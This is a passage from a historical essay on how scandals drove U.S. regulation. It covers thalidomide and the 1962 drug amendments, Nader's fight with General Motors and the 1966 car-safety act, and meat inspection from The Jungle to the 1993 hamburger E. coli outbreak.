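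FDA investigators eventually attributed birth defects in 17 American babies to thalidomide. They found that ten of the mothers had taken Merrell's trial tablets and about seven had obtained the drug abroad, but Tantibanchachai says all 17 mothers were in the trials. The number of pregnant women in the trials is also uncertain. Tantibanchachai gives at least 207 and Swann more than 600. Kelsey thought there were probably not many more cases, but she did not believe the FDA had found them all. Doctors had handed out tablets without keeping records, some parents did not want publicity, and the count left out miscarriages and stillbirths.

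### A bill about drug prices

While Kelsey was reviewing Kevadon, the Senate was debating drug prices and competition. A 1958 Federal Trade Commission report on the antibiotics market had found that a third to a half of the price went on marketing, that prices were unusually rigid, and that companies might be using some patents in ways that broke antitrust law. Wilkening (2021) describes the report as the starting point for Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and had been the Democratic candidate for vice president in 1956. His hearings on the industry opened in December 1959 and dealt mainly with high prices, monopoly and patents.

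Witnesses also kept bringing up the quality of the drugs. Swann recalls a former company executive who, while testifying about misleading advertisements, added that, worse still, some of the products did not work. In another example, an advertisement for the heart drug nitroglycerin cited a favorable medical journal article about a different form of the drug. These complaints suited Kefauver's case. A patient who paid a high price for a useless drug was cheated on both price and quality, and a company could charge more for a slightly altered drug if it did not have to show that the new version was better.

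Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, in April 1961. The record of that autumn's hearings is titled *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1961), and one whole volume covers patents. The bill proposed limiting a company's exclusive rights to a new drug to three years, after which the company would have to license competitors to make the drug in return for royalties. It also included an efficacy requirement, more FDA control over drug testing and rules on generic names, the common names that any maker can use for a drug. The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill.

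The Kennedy administration took little interest in Kefauver's bill at first. Wilbur Cohen managed legislation for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which included the FDA. In an interview for the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), he remembered the bill's patent proposals as "problem number 37" on a list headed by schools and medical insurance for the elderly. In September 1961 his department told Kefauver that it shared his aims but could not endorse the bill.

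By the following spring the President supported much of the bill without its main price provision. In his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), released on April 11, Kennedy accepted that compulsory licensing, which would have made patent holders license competitors, needed more study. He asked Eastland's Senate Judiciary Committee to pass the rest, including generic names, disclosure of side effects in advertising, and rules to ensure that drugs were effective. Without mentioning thalidomide, he also asked for manufacturers to report harmful effects and for the government to have power to withdraw a drug if there was substantial doubt that it was safe or effective.

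The bill was weakened again soon afterward, a few weeks before mid-July. Morton Mintz, a *Washington Post* reporter, wrote in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents in the Senate, mostly Republicans friendly to the industry, "gutted" it in a secret meeting that Kefauver didn't know about.

### The newspaper story

The thalidomide disaster went largely unnoticed in the United States for months after the German withdrawal, although Americans had several chances to learn about it. *Time* reported on the drug in February. In April Taussig, who had seen the effects in Germany herself, described the births there to a meeting of physicians, and she then testified before the House committee that was considering drug legislation. Swann found only a couple of short reports in the *New York Times* and from the Associated Press.

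Kefauver's staff changed this by offering the press an American story. They had learned of Kelsey's dispute with Merrell and tipped off the *Post*, where an editor who wanted a reporter with a capacity for outrage gave the story to Mintz, who had never written about drugs. It appeared on July 15, 1962 under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market" and credited Kelsey's "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing "hundreds or indeed thousands" of births without arms or legs. That estimate is reasonable, since West Germany, with a much smaller population, had more than 5,000.

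Newspapers across the country took up the story. On August 1 Kennedy opened a press conference by demanding more protection from harmful or worthless drugs, and Swann recalls him warning that tablets might still be in American medicine cabinets. The same day, a Senate subcommittee under Hubert Humphrey questioned the FDA about the trials, and newspapers had a second scandal to report, the 2.5 million tablets. Six days later Kennedy gave Kelsey the government's highest award for civilian employees, although the year's winners had already been announced. She understood that Kefauver's group had put her name forward.

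Opposition to the bill collapsed. The Senate passed it unanimously in August, though Kefauver failed to restore a price measure on the floor. The vote was reported in the headlines of *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper article, as both a victory for him and a defeat for the plan to lower prices. The House unanimously passed a version sponsored by Oren Harris of Arkansas, and Kennedy signed the final law, often called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, on October 10.

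The people closest to these events mostly agreed that thalidomide got the law passed. Time's *Medicine* column concluded that national shock had done what Kefauver's three-year inquiry could not. The historian Richard McFadyen, who interviewed Cohen, thought that Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. Kelsey remembered that years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away". Clarke, in *50 Years*, goes too far in suggesting that the legislation might never have been proposed if Kelsey had not held out, because Kefauver introduced his bill 15 months before the *Post* story. The disaster won the votes for a law whose text came mostly from nearly three years of hearings.

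### What the law required

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* replaced premarket notification with premarket approval. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless they agreed on more time.

The law also defined the "substantial evidence" companies needed to show that a drug works. It meant adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including tests on patients, so doctors' testimonials were not enough. A well-controlled test compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, to separate the drug's effect from natural recovery. The evidence had to allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug would do what its label promised.

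The main requirements look like this beside the thalidomide case:

| Requirement in 1962 | What had happened with thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Proof of efficacy from well-controlled tests | Merrell relied heavily on testimonials, but the drug did work as a sedative |
| Approval before sale | Merrell could have started selling if the FDA had missed a 60-day deadline |
| Consent from people in drug trials | Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental |
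| Reports of adverse effects, during trials and after approval | Merrell did not volunteer what it knew about nerve damage |
| Power to require animal tests, supervision and records in trials | Merrell had not tested pregnant animals, and many doctors kept poor records or none |

The rules on trials addressed the American harm most directly, because all ten births linked to Merrell's tablets resulted from the company's distribution of them to doctors. Senator Jacob Javits of New York had asked whether people knew when they were taking experimental drugs, and his amendment on consent was a last-minute addition to the bill. It let doctors go without consent if they thought that obtaining it was not feasible or, in their professional judgment, was against the patient's interests. The law let the Secretary require animal tests before human trials but did not compel him to, and it did not mention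 tests on pregnant animals. In 1963 the FDA used its new powers to make companies submit their animal data and trial plans before giving a new drug to people. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed these submissions.

Section 103 of the law required companies to keep records of clinical experience with approved drugs and to send any reports the Secretary requested, contrary to EBSCO's statement that the law made no provision for following drugs after approval. If a drug posed an imminent hazard, the Secretary could suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterward.

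Other sections were not closely related to the births. They required good manufacturing practice and gave inspectors more access to factories. Labels had to show a drug's generic name at least half as large as its brand name, and advertisements to doctors had to summarize side effects and effectiveness. The FDA took over regulating prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, which gave it some of the authority the drafters of the 1938 Act had wanted it to have.

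Congress applied the efficacy requirement less strictly to older drugs. Drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 counted as approved, and the agency had to wait two years before it could withdraw them for lack of efficacy in their existing uses. Some drugs already on sale that did not count as new under the old law were exempt from the requirement, as long as their labels made no new claims.

### Why efficacy survived and the price provisions did not

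An efficacy test would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Doctors later found that the drug relieves a painful complication of leprosy and helps to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA allowed its sale for leprosy in July 1998, but required doctors and patients to register, and women to take pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. The 1960 application needed proof of safety in pregnancy, which the 1938 Act already allowed Kelsey to insist on.

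The efficacy requirement stayed in the bill partly because it was already there. Kefauver had spent two years collecting evidence of useless drugs, and the President had endorsed the requirement in April. Once the births had made opposition to drug regulation embarrassing, members of Congress did not need to ask whether each section would have prevented them. The requirement was also easy to defend as a safety measure. According to an older official FDA history, Congress recognized that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". Every medicine carries some risk, and a patient who takes a useless one accepts that risk for nothing. The FDA had informally weighed drugs' benefits against their risks since 1938. Merrell had argued in 1961 that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not easily kill themselves with it. Kelsey saw some truth in this but thought it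 did not outweigh the unknowns about the drug.

Kelsey's complaint about Merrell's evidence was another link between thalidomide and Kefauver's bill. She had asked for properly designed studies in place of testimonials, though mainly to show safety. The 1962 law required well-controlled studies to show efficacy, and companies running them would also watch patients more carefully for harm. That would have helped detect thalidomide's nerve damage. It would have revealed the birth defects only if the trials had followed enough pregnant women, and children would have been injured in the process.

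The price provisions had no such connection to the births, and Mintz judged that companies found competitive pricing "far more repugnant" than rules on safety and efficacy. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that Austin Smith, president of the manufacturers' association, told Kefauver's committee that there was no need to limit prices at all. The bill lost its provision for compulsory licensing after three years and its plan to make the patent on a modified drug depend on the drug's therapeutic value. An early version gave the Secretary the final say on whether the modification was an improvement, but by April 1962 the Secretary could only advise. The final law only required the Secretary to answer the patent office's questions about drugs. It let factory inspectors examine many company records but expressly excluded pricing data.

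The rule on generic names was the main remnant of Kefauver's effort to lower prices. Kennedy had hoped it would encourage doctors to prescribe by generic name, which would let patients buy the cheapest version. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, points out that the law left out most of the measures for price competition while making companies run expensive trials. A campaign against high prices ended with a law that raised the cost of developing drugs. How much the law also affected the supply of new drugs is disputed.

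Neither the disaster account nor the capture account explains the whole law. If legislators had been responding only to the birth defects, they would have tightened safety tests and the rules for trials but had little reason to require proof of efficacy. If the industry had been in control, a bill it had opposed since 1961 would not have passed with the efficacy requirement intact. The companies lost on efficacy but won on patents and prices, where newspaper stories about damaged babies did not help Kefauver. Herder (2023) warns in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that a focus on one notorious drug can hide the longer institutional history behind a reform. The 1962 law is an example, because its most important rule, the efficacy requirement, answered complaints that witnesses had made before Lenz identified the cause of the birth defects.

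### Britain, West Germany and the European directive

Britain had no official review of new medicines when thalidomide went on sale there. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop. The committee had no legal powers and relied on a promise by the drug industry's trade associations that their members would not test or sell new drugs without its agreement. In 1964 it began asking doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards. The Medicines Act 1968 replaced the voluntary arrangement with compulsory licenses based on a product's safety, quality and efficacy. The licensing system started in 1971, nine years after Kennedy signed the American law.

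West Germany had the most victims and moved more slowly. It passed its first comprehensive drug law in 1961, some months before Lenz's announcement, but that law only required companies to register their products, not to prove them safe or effective. Amendments in 1964 required companies to document their tests of new substances. An act passed in 1976, which took effect in 1978, introduced full premarket approval, with proof of quality, safety and efficacy. It also made manufacturers liable for injuries from their medicines without proof of fault. The act placed this liability on companies, which had to carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee, although EBSCO describes the scheme as compensation from the state when state licensing failed.

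The European Economic Community, which then had six members including West Germany, adopted its first directive on medicines in January 1965. It required each country to authorize medicines before sale and to refuse any that were harmful or that the maker had not adequately shown to work. Directives take effect through national laws, so a member government could delay. West Germany took eleven years to pass the act that brought in full approval.

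By the late 1970s all these systems had an efficacy requirement, so it is harder to dismiss the American one as an accident of Kefauver's interest in prices. The countries differed more in timing and legal force. EBSCO suggests that other countries responded more comprehensively because they had more victims. That may be true of compensation, which mattered more where thousands of families needed it. It does not explain the speed of reform, since the United States, with 17 known cases, passed a binding law within a year of the German withdrawal, while West Germany, with more than 5,000, did not require approval until 1976.

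Two advantages help explain why the United States acted quickly. It already had an agency that reviewed new drugs, so Congress could amend a working system, while Britain had to create a committee first and West Germany had only just introduced registration. Congress also had Kefauver's bill pending in the summer of 1962, and the President had already asked for most of its contents.

The near miss may also have helped. Kelsey gave Americans an example of regulation that had worked, and her case showed how easily it could have failed. British and German officials had no such success, and families there spent years in disputes over blame and money. In Britain those disputes restricted what newspapers could print. In 1972 the courts stopped the *Sunday Times* from publishing an article on the case, to protect lawsuits that had been running for about a decade. The European Court of Human Rights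 ruled in 1979 that this had violated free speech. The ban came too late to explain why Britain waited until 1968 to pass the Medicines Act, but similar worries about pending cases had limited reporting before then. In the United States, a Senate aide could give a reporter the details of a drug company's dealings with the government, and the *Post* could put them on its front page.

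## How a corporate scandal brought federal car-safety standards

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 105 people, and the FDA linked thalidomide to birth defects in 17 American babies. Road crashes killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965 alone. Congress acted to regulate car design the following year, but no single crash prompted it. Road deaths were numerous but scattered, and each one looked like a local accident with a driver to blame. According to the Federal Highway Administration's history of the period, President Truman told a safety conference in 1947 that if the previous year's 33,500 deaths had happened "at the same time in a single community", the shocked country would have used every resource to prevent it from happening again.

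A Senate hearing in March 1966 finally drew a national audience. At the hearing, the president of General Motors (GM) apologized because his company had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of its cars. Six months later, a bill for federal car-safety standards became law, and no member of either house had voted against it.

### Why earlier campaigns changed little

Until the 1960s, most safety campaigns tried to improve drivers. A conference that Truman called in 1946 drew up an Action Program of better licensing, uniform traffic laws, driver education, stricter enforcement and safer roads, and left the states to carry it out. Truman complained that people in his home state, Missouri, could buy a driver's license at a drugstore for 25 cents. As a senator he had tried to pass federal licensing rules, but the bill failed in the House because members thought the subject belonged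 to the states. In 1961 the government opened a national register of drivers who had lost their licenses for drunk driving or for an offense that killed someone. By September 1963 the states had made two million checks against it and found 22,000 matches.

Supporters could point to the fall in deaths per mile driven, which lasted from 1947 to 1961 according to Tedlow and Hundt's *Cars and Carnage* (1992). But as Nader later pointed out, nobody had published a comparison of towns with and without the Action Program, so the campaigns' share of the improvement is unknown. After 1961 the rate rose again and total deaths climbed every year, partly because the baby boom meant more young men were driving. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal road-building agency, also found evidence against the idea that a few bad drivers caused most accidents. It found that almost entirely different people crashed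 from one year to the next, and that taking every driver with two or more accidents off the road would have made virtually no difference to the following year's total.

Doctors who treated crash injuries wanted changes to the car. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon, urged manufacturers to pad dashboards and remove the protruding knobs that tore his patients' faces. Surgeons' organizations called for safer designs in the mid-1950s. The doctors had no power to require these changes, and most manufacturers believed that buyers did not care about safety. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, an essay from around the time of the 1966 debate, quotes the Ford executive Lee Iacocca as saying, "Styling sells cars and safety does not."

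The usual evidence that safety did not sell was Ford's 1956 safety package, which included stronger door latches and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry joked that Ford had sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars. Nader thought the evidence was poor. Ford had barely restyled its 1956 model, while Chevrolet and Plymouth had changed theirs. In 1957, Ford's Robert McNamara also released sales figures and surveys showing that the safety options attracted buyers. About one buyer in seven ordered seat belts. That was a good result for a new option, but it meant that even a successful sales campaign would have protected only a minority.

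Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama ran a congressional subcommittee on traffic safety from 1956. His hearings gave doctors, engineers and crash researchers their first public forum on how cars contributed to injuries. In 1961 a Commerce Department witness opposed even a federal standard for brake fluid, and Roberts replied that he was "getting tired of introducing bills and holding hearings". Congress passed laws on brake fluid in 1962 and seat belts in 1963, but they covered only those products.

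Roberts's bill on cars bought by the government passed the House in 1959 and 1962 but died in the Senate both times. It became law in 1964, after he agreed to support Senator Warren Magnuson's measure on medical care for commercial fishermen. Magnuson chaired the committee that had to approve the car bill. Roberts lost his seat that November. The General Services Administration (GSA), which bought about 60,000 cars a year for the government, then issued 17 standards, including padded dashboards and steering wheels that absorbed impact. Time reported that the manufacturers' association got the list softened, though the industry also adopted some of the features itself.

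### From preventing crashes to surviving them

The driver campaigns assumed that safety meant preventing crashes. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a midair collision as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied why some people lived through them. He examined cases of people who had survived falls from great heights and concluded that the body could withstand very large forces if they were spread over a wide area and the person slowed gradually. At Cornell University's medical college he applied the idea to aircraft and later to cars. He compared passengers to badly packed fragile goods.

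Injuries in a car crash usually come from what researchers called the second collision, when the car stops and the people inside keep moving until they hit the interior or are thrown out. Time reported that the steering wheel impaled a fifth of the people who died in cars. Another three-fifths died from hitting the instrument panel, roof, windshield or its pillars, or from being thrown out. Designers could change all of these parts without knowing what had caused the crash.

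William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, described this in public health terms. He treated mechanical energy as the cause of injury, much as a microbe causes an infection. Officials could therefore reduce deaths by keeping that energy from reaching the body as well as by changing people's behavior. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on traffic policy for New York's governor, brought the argument into national politics with his article "Epidemic on the Highways" in April 1959. The same month Nader, then a young lawyer, published "The Safe Car You Can't Buy". Moynihan joined the Labor Department under President Kennedy, and in 1964 he hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day. Working at night, Nader wrote a long report on the federal role in highway safety, but it attracted no attention.

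Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that safety measures are more reliable when they do not need people's "voluntary and repeated cooperation", and that engineers can prevent an injury before anyone fully understands the accident. He wanted cars to protect careless and drunk drivers, as well as the people they hit. Focusing on cars rather than drivers made federal regulation much more practical. Washington could not retrain every driver, and the states guarded their power over licenses, but only four major American companies made cars, and they sold them across state lines.

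The National Safety Council, whose slogans Nader had mocked, reasonably objected that he had ignored whether people wore seat belts, without which safer interiors would be much less effective. It took years to persuade or compel most Americans to wear belts.

### *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the detectives

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on November 30, 1965. He spent most of it attacking the whole system of traffic safety. For example, he wrote that the car and insurance industries paid the senior staff of the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, who worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants. But the first chapter was about one car, the Chevrolet Corvair of 1960 to 1963.

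The Corvair was a compact with its engine in the back and an unusual rear suspension. Each rear wheel sat rigidly at the end of a half-axle that pivoted near the middle of the car. In a hard turn, the outer wheel could tilt under the body and lose its grip, and Nader charged that the car could then skid violently and roll over. He accused GM of hiding the fault and called the Corvair "one of the greatest acts of industrial irresponsibility" of the century. The book sold modestly at first, according to *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026).

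GM was already defending lawsuits over the Corvair. Shortly before Nader's book was published, it hired investigators, and it later said it wanted to know whether he was working for the people suing. But the investigators also asked his acquaintances whether he was anti-Semitic, because his parents came from Lebanon. Nader reported harassing telephone calls and approaches by women who seemed to be trying to compromise him, one of them in a supermarket. *The New Republic*, *The New York Times* and others published the story in early March 1966. On March 9 GM admitted to a "routine investigation" and denied any harassment.

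Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee, suspected an attempt to intimidate one of his witnesses. He summoned GM's president, James Roche, to testify on March 22 before a packed room and a national television audience. Roche said he had not known about the investigation while it was going on, but he took responsibility for it and apologized to Nader. He also promised more research on "the second collision", using the critics' term. Nader was on every network's news that evening. He later sued GM for invasion of privacy, and the company paid him $425,000 in 1970 without admitting guilt. He used the money to found public-interest organizations, according to *Unsafe At Any Speed*, an anniversary page on his website.

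The hearing gave reporters a person to follow and a company that had admitted wrongdoing, although neither was connected to a particular death. Without such a story, it remained hard to interest editors in road safety. During the Nixon administration, *Washington Monthly* still complained that the press left the prevention of traffic deaths to magazines like *Parade* and *Reader's Digest*.

### How the bill became stricter

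Legislation was under way before the detectives became news. Ribicoff had opened his hearings in March 1965. That August Congress asked the states to have federally approved safety programs, but negotiators had removed the penalty for states that did not. In January 1966 President Johnson announced that he would propose a national law, and on February 1 *The Washington Post* endorsed minimum federal standards for car design. Johnson sent Congress his plan on March 2, a week before GM's admission.

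Johnson's bill allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards. According to a history by the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, Ribicoff attacked this discretion, and the manufacturers opposed mandatory standards. On June 23 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version that ordered the Secretary to issue standards by fixed dates. The Senate passed it the next day, 76 to 0. The House added provisions on used vehicles, trucks and buses and passed its version in August, 371 to 0. Johnson signed the final law on September 9.

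Some federal law was therefore likely even without the scandal. Tedlow and Hundt note that some observers trace the start of regulation to the rising death rate, the GSA's rules and new state laws. An essay in The New York Review of Books said the revolt against the carmakers had "long been brewing" and cited John Keats's critical 1958 book, *The Insolent Chariots*. Mashaw and Harfst point to the reforming mood of Johnson's presidency and the confidence in technology that came with the race to the moon.

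These explanations account well for why there was a bill, but less well for why it became stricter between March and June, or why nobody voted against it when, by the Senate committee's count, one American worker in six depended on the car industry. The scandal, which left the companies in a weak position to ask for trust, is the best explanation for both, although the evidence is mainly the timing. The vote did not show that buyers had come to demand safety. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet argued at the time that the public "doesn't want a safe car" because safety brought no status.

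### What the Act required

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined safety to include protecting people from unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur", which made DeHaven's and Haddon's idea part of federal law. The Secretary had to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and new and revised ones a year later. Nobody could sell a new vehicle that failed to meet a standard, and manufacturers had to certify on a permanent label that each vehicle complied. Officials could inspect factories, examine records and demand performance data. The Act also required labels and a grading system for tires.

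A manufacturer that found a safety defect in cars already sold had to write to the first buyers by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and the repair. The Secretary could order such a notice if the company disagreed. Mashaw and Harfst call this power almost an afterthought. Congress expected to make cars safer mainly through the standards, by forcing companies to develop safety technology they would otherwise have neglected, with cost a secondary concern.

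A new National Traffic Safety Agency in the Commerce Department would run the program. Haddon became the first head of the agency, which was the forerunner of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress authorized $11 million for the first year, not counting the work on tires. The industry had just committed $10 million to a safety institute at the University of Michigan.

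The manufacturers had lost the main argument, since they no longer decided alone how safe a car should be. They also lost a possible defense in court. The Act says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, so injured people could still sue. But several terms suited the industry:

- The first standards had to build on existing ones, mainly the GSA's list, which Nader thought the manufacturers had already diluted, and the industry's own engineering recommendations.
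- States could not impose a different standard on the same aspect of a car's performance, which spared companies from designing for conflicting state rules.
- Violations carried civil fines of up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series, and no criminal penalties. GM later paid Nader more than that maximum.
- Companies had to tell owners about defects but did not have to pay for the repairs.

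The Act required manufacturers to pay for repairs only on cars still in dealers' hands, although the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress states the requirement more broadly. Congress extended free repairs to owners in 1974.

The capture account explains the ban on differing state standards fairly well, but not the Act as a whole, because the companies had fought mandatory federal standards and lost. A separate Highway Safety Act, signed the same day, covered drivers and roads. It required state safety programs and, unlike the 1965 measure, threatened states with a loss of highway money.

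### Was the Corvair unusually dangerous?

In September 1970 Nader asked the Secretary of Transportation to investigate the Corvair, and the government tested it in Texas the next year. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) compared a 1963 Corvair with a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a 1967 Corvair with the newer suspension. The engineers measured cornering in g, sideways acceleration as a fraction of gravity. Up to about 0.4 g the early Corvair behaved like most cars and tended to run wide in a turn. Between 0.4 and 0.5 g the back began to swing out, so the car turned more sharply than the driver intended. It became uncontrollable at about 0.6 g, about the same limit as its rivals. Ordinary drivers rarely go above 0.3 g, even to avoid an obstacle. NHTSA concluded that the early Corvair had no abnormal risk of losing control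 or rolling over.

The accident records were less clear. In Utah, after adjustment for drivers' ages, rollovers caused most of the damage in 9.1 percent of Corvair accidents, compared with 9.2 percent for other light American cars and 21.4 percent for Volkswagens and Renaults. A second study found rates of 14.8 percent for Corvairs and 10.9 percent for light American cars. NHTSA called this difference slight, but the Corvair's rate was about a third higher. Both studies mixed early Corvairs with some later ones.

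Three outside engineers reviewed the government's Corvair study in Resler, Wright and Caldwell's *Panel Evaluation of the NHTSA Approach to the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling* (1972). According to *This Day In History*, they found its conclusions "reasonable, appropriate and sound". Nader called the study a "whitewash" and objected that the 1963 car differed from earlier ones. The government replied that the first significant changes to the car came in 1964.

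A better objection is that NHTSA tested every car at its maximum recommended load. *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, an article on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor, argues that this probably hid the fault. In an empty Corvair the rear wheels leaned outward at the top, which made it easier for the outer wheel to tuck under in a turn. Weight in the back pushed the body down and straightened the wheels. The racing driver Jerry Titus had found in 1960 that a lightly loaded Corvair lost grip abruptly in fast corners, and that about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver largely fixed the problem. One of Nader's associates had asked NHTSA to test the cars fully loaded as well, but the agency tested them only fully loaded.

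This explanation fits the car's design and the reports of other experienced drivers. It is still an inference, because NHTSA did not publish the wheel angles of the loaded car or repeat the tests with only a driver aboard. The Corvair was probably no worse overall than other small rear-engined cars of its time, and the Volkswagen did worse in NHTSA's tests. But the study did not test the Corvair the way people most often drove it, so it did not clear the car.

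The Act did not depend on whether the Corvair was unsafe. Manufacturers had to meet its standards only in vehicles built after the standards took effect, and GM had already redesigned the Corvair's suspension. By 1972 there was still no federal standard for handling. The argument for padded interiors and collapsible steering columns came from research on what happened to people in crashes of every kind, and would have been just as strong if the Corvair had been a safe car.

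The charge mattered because of how GM responded to it. The company was facing lawsuits over the Corvair and feared that Nader was helping the plaintiffs, so it hired detectives to investigate him, which made him famous. To provoke that response, the charge only had to be plausible enough to worry GM's lawyers. Roche apologized for the investigation, not for the car, so the 1972 findings, even if they were right, did not undermine the scandal that had helped pass the Act.

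## How food poisonings and exposés changed meat and food inspection

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth in Chicago's packinghouses and led Congress to pass the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, about four months after the book was published. No outbreak of illness had prompted the law, just as no particular crash prompted the 1966 car-safety law, which followed a hearing on General Motors' detectives. In 1993 hamburgers from one restaurant chain poisoned hundreds of people, and the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) responded mainly by reinterpreting a law it already enforced. A series of outbreaks between 2006 and 2009 led to a new law, the Food Safety Modernization Act, but President Obama did not sign it until January 2011.

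### *The Jungle* and the packers

Sinclair, a recent convert to socialism, went to Chicago in October 1904 to write about packinghouse workers who had just lost a strike. He told an interviewer in 1906 that he had visited the plants three times, once on an ordinary guided tour (Wade 1991, *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*). He wanted readers to be angry about how employers treated workers, but they reacted to his brief descriptions of rats and spoiled meat. He later said he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach by accident.

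In the usual account, given in the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair*, an uproar over *The Jungle* prompted Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana to introduce an inspection bill. A popular history by Klein adds that meat sales fell, Germany and France banned American meat products, and President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to publish a damaging report unless Congress acted.

Roosevelt distrusted Sinclair and told a journalist that three-quarters of what Sinclair said was false. He sent two teams to Chicago. The first, officials from the USDA's Bureau of Animal Industry, which already inspected meat there, accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation and found no evidence that poisoned rats went into food. The second, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, who had no experience of the industry, reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where they put meat. Roosevelt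 used the second report and held back the first until members of the House forced him to release it.

In *Playing the Defense*, an economist's critique of the meat laws, Newman (2024) gives the Bureau's findings extra weight because the Bureau could have used a scandal to ask for a bigger budget. But the Bureau also had reason to defend the plants, since Sinclair had accused federal inspectors of overlooking diseased animals.

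Federal meat inspection was already 15 years old in 1906. Before Congress passed the inspection law in 1891, European governments had banned American pork, citing parasites. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the law partly to the fears of local slaughterhouses, which faced cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and of the farmers who sold livestock to the packers. The packers came to like the system because taxpayers paid for it and the federal stamp reassured customers. By the mid-1890s it covered 76 percent of the beef and 52 percent of the pork sold across state lines or abroad.

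In May 1906 the Senate passed Beveridge's bill, which would have made inspection compulsory and charged the packers for it. In the House, two members friendly to the packers helped draft a version that put the cost back on taxpayers. Thomas Wilson, who represented the big firms at the hearings, said the firms had no objection to any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller companies outside the inspection system never lost money on condemned animals. The final Act made inspection compulsory for interstate and export meat, let the USDA set sanitary standards, and had taxpayers cover the cost.

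The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the large packers lobbied for the law to burden their small competitors. Newman instead thinks that reformers and politicians started the bill, and that the packers fought it until they could turn it to their advantage. The change in who paid is good evidence for this account. It is weaker evidence for Newman's further claim that the law served the packers at the public's expense, because the packers also accepted inspectors who could condemn their products. Newman points out that the number of meatpacking firms fell from 1,367 to 1,080 in the decade after 1889, but those years included a severe depression, and he himself says the big packers had lower costs.

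Law and Libecap estimated how each state's industries and reform groups affected its senators' votes on the other food law of 1906, the Pure Food and Drug Act. They studied votes in March 1903 and February 1906, controlling for party and ideology. In 1903, senators from states with large patent-medicine industries and from states that made blended whiskey were less likely to support taking up the bill. Senators from straight-whiskey states were 42 percentage points more likely to support it. Dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a measure of the reformers' strength, made no clear difference.

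By 1906 the patent-medicine and blended-whiskey industries no longer had a detectable effect on senators' votes. Temperance dues did have one, with an increase of one standard deviation in a state's dues making its senators an estimated 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The straight-whiskey advantage had barely changed, at 39 points. This pattern fits Law and Libecap's argument that the press made open opposition too risky while the industries that stood to gain kept pushing. But it rests on only two votes, and much else changed in Washington between them.

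*The Jungle* can explain little of the change in the Senate, because the Senate voted on February 21, the same month the book came out. The series on patent medicines that *Collier's* magazine had begun the previous October is a more likely cause. The novel had a clearer effect on the meat law that followed in June. Law and Libecap found little evidence that canned meat, dressed beef or other processed foods had poisoned people on a large scale, so disgust and distrust did more than deaths to make the subject urgent.

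### The hamburger outbreak of 1993

Federal inspectors continued to check carcasses mainly by looking at, touching and smelling them, methods that cannot detect bacteria. *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain first linked to human illness in 1982, lives in cattle without making them sick and can get onto meat during slaughter. Grinding moves it from the surface into the middle of a hamburger, where it can survive light cooking. It causes bloody diarrhea and sometimes hemolytic uremic syndrome, the most common cause of sudden kidney failure in children.

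On January 13, 1993, a physician told Washington State's health department about a cluster of children with hemolytic uremic syndrome. Within days, investigators compared 16 patients with healthy neighbors of similar ages and linked the illness to Jack in the Box, a hamburger chain. A recall that began on January 18 recovered about 273,000 patties, a fifth of the suspect meat, so customers had probably eaten most of the other million or so. Investigators traced the meat to five American slaughter plants and one in Canada but could not identify a single source.

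CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report by the federal disease agency, counted more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths in Washington, Idaho, California and Nevada. Washington had three of the deaths and 477 cases, and the median age of its patients was seven and a half. A later CDC summary, *We Were There*, gives more than 700 illnesses, and National Law Review repeats the often-quoted figure of 732. The totals probably differ because some sources defined a case more strictly than others. Washington's doctors reported 602 patients, and adding the other three states' cases gives 708.

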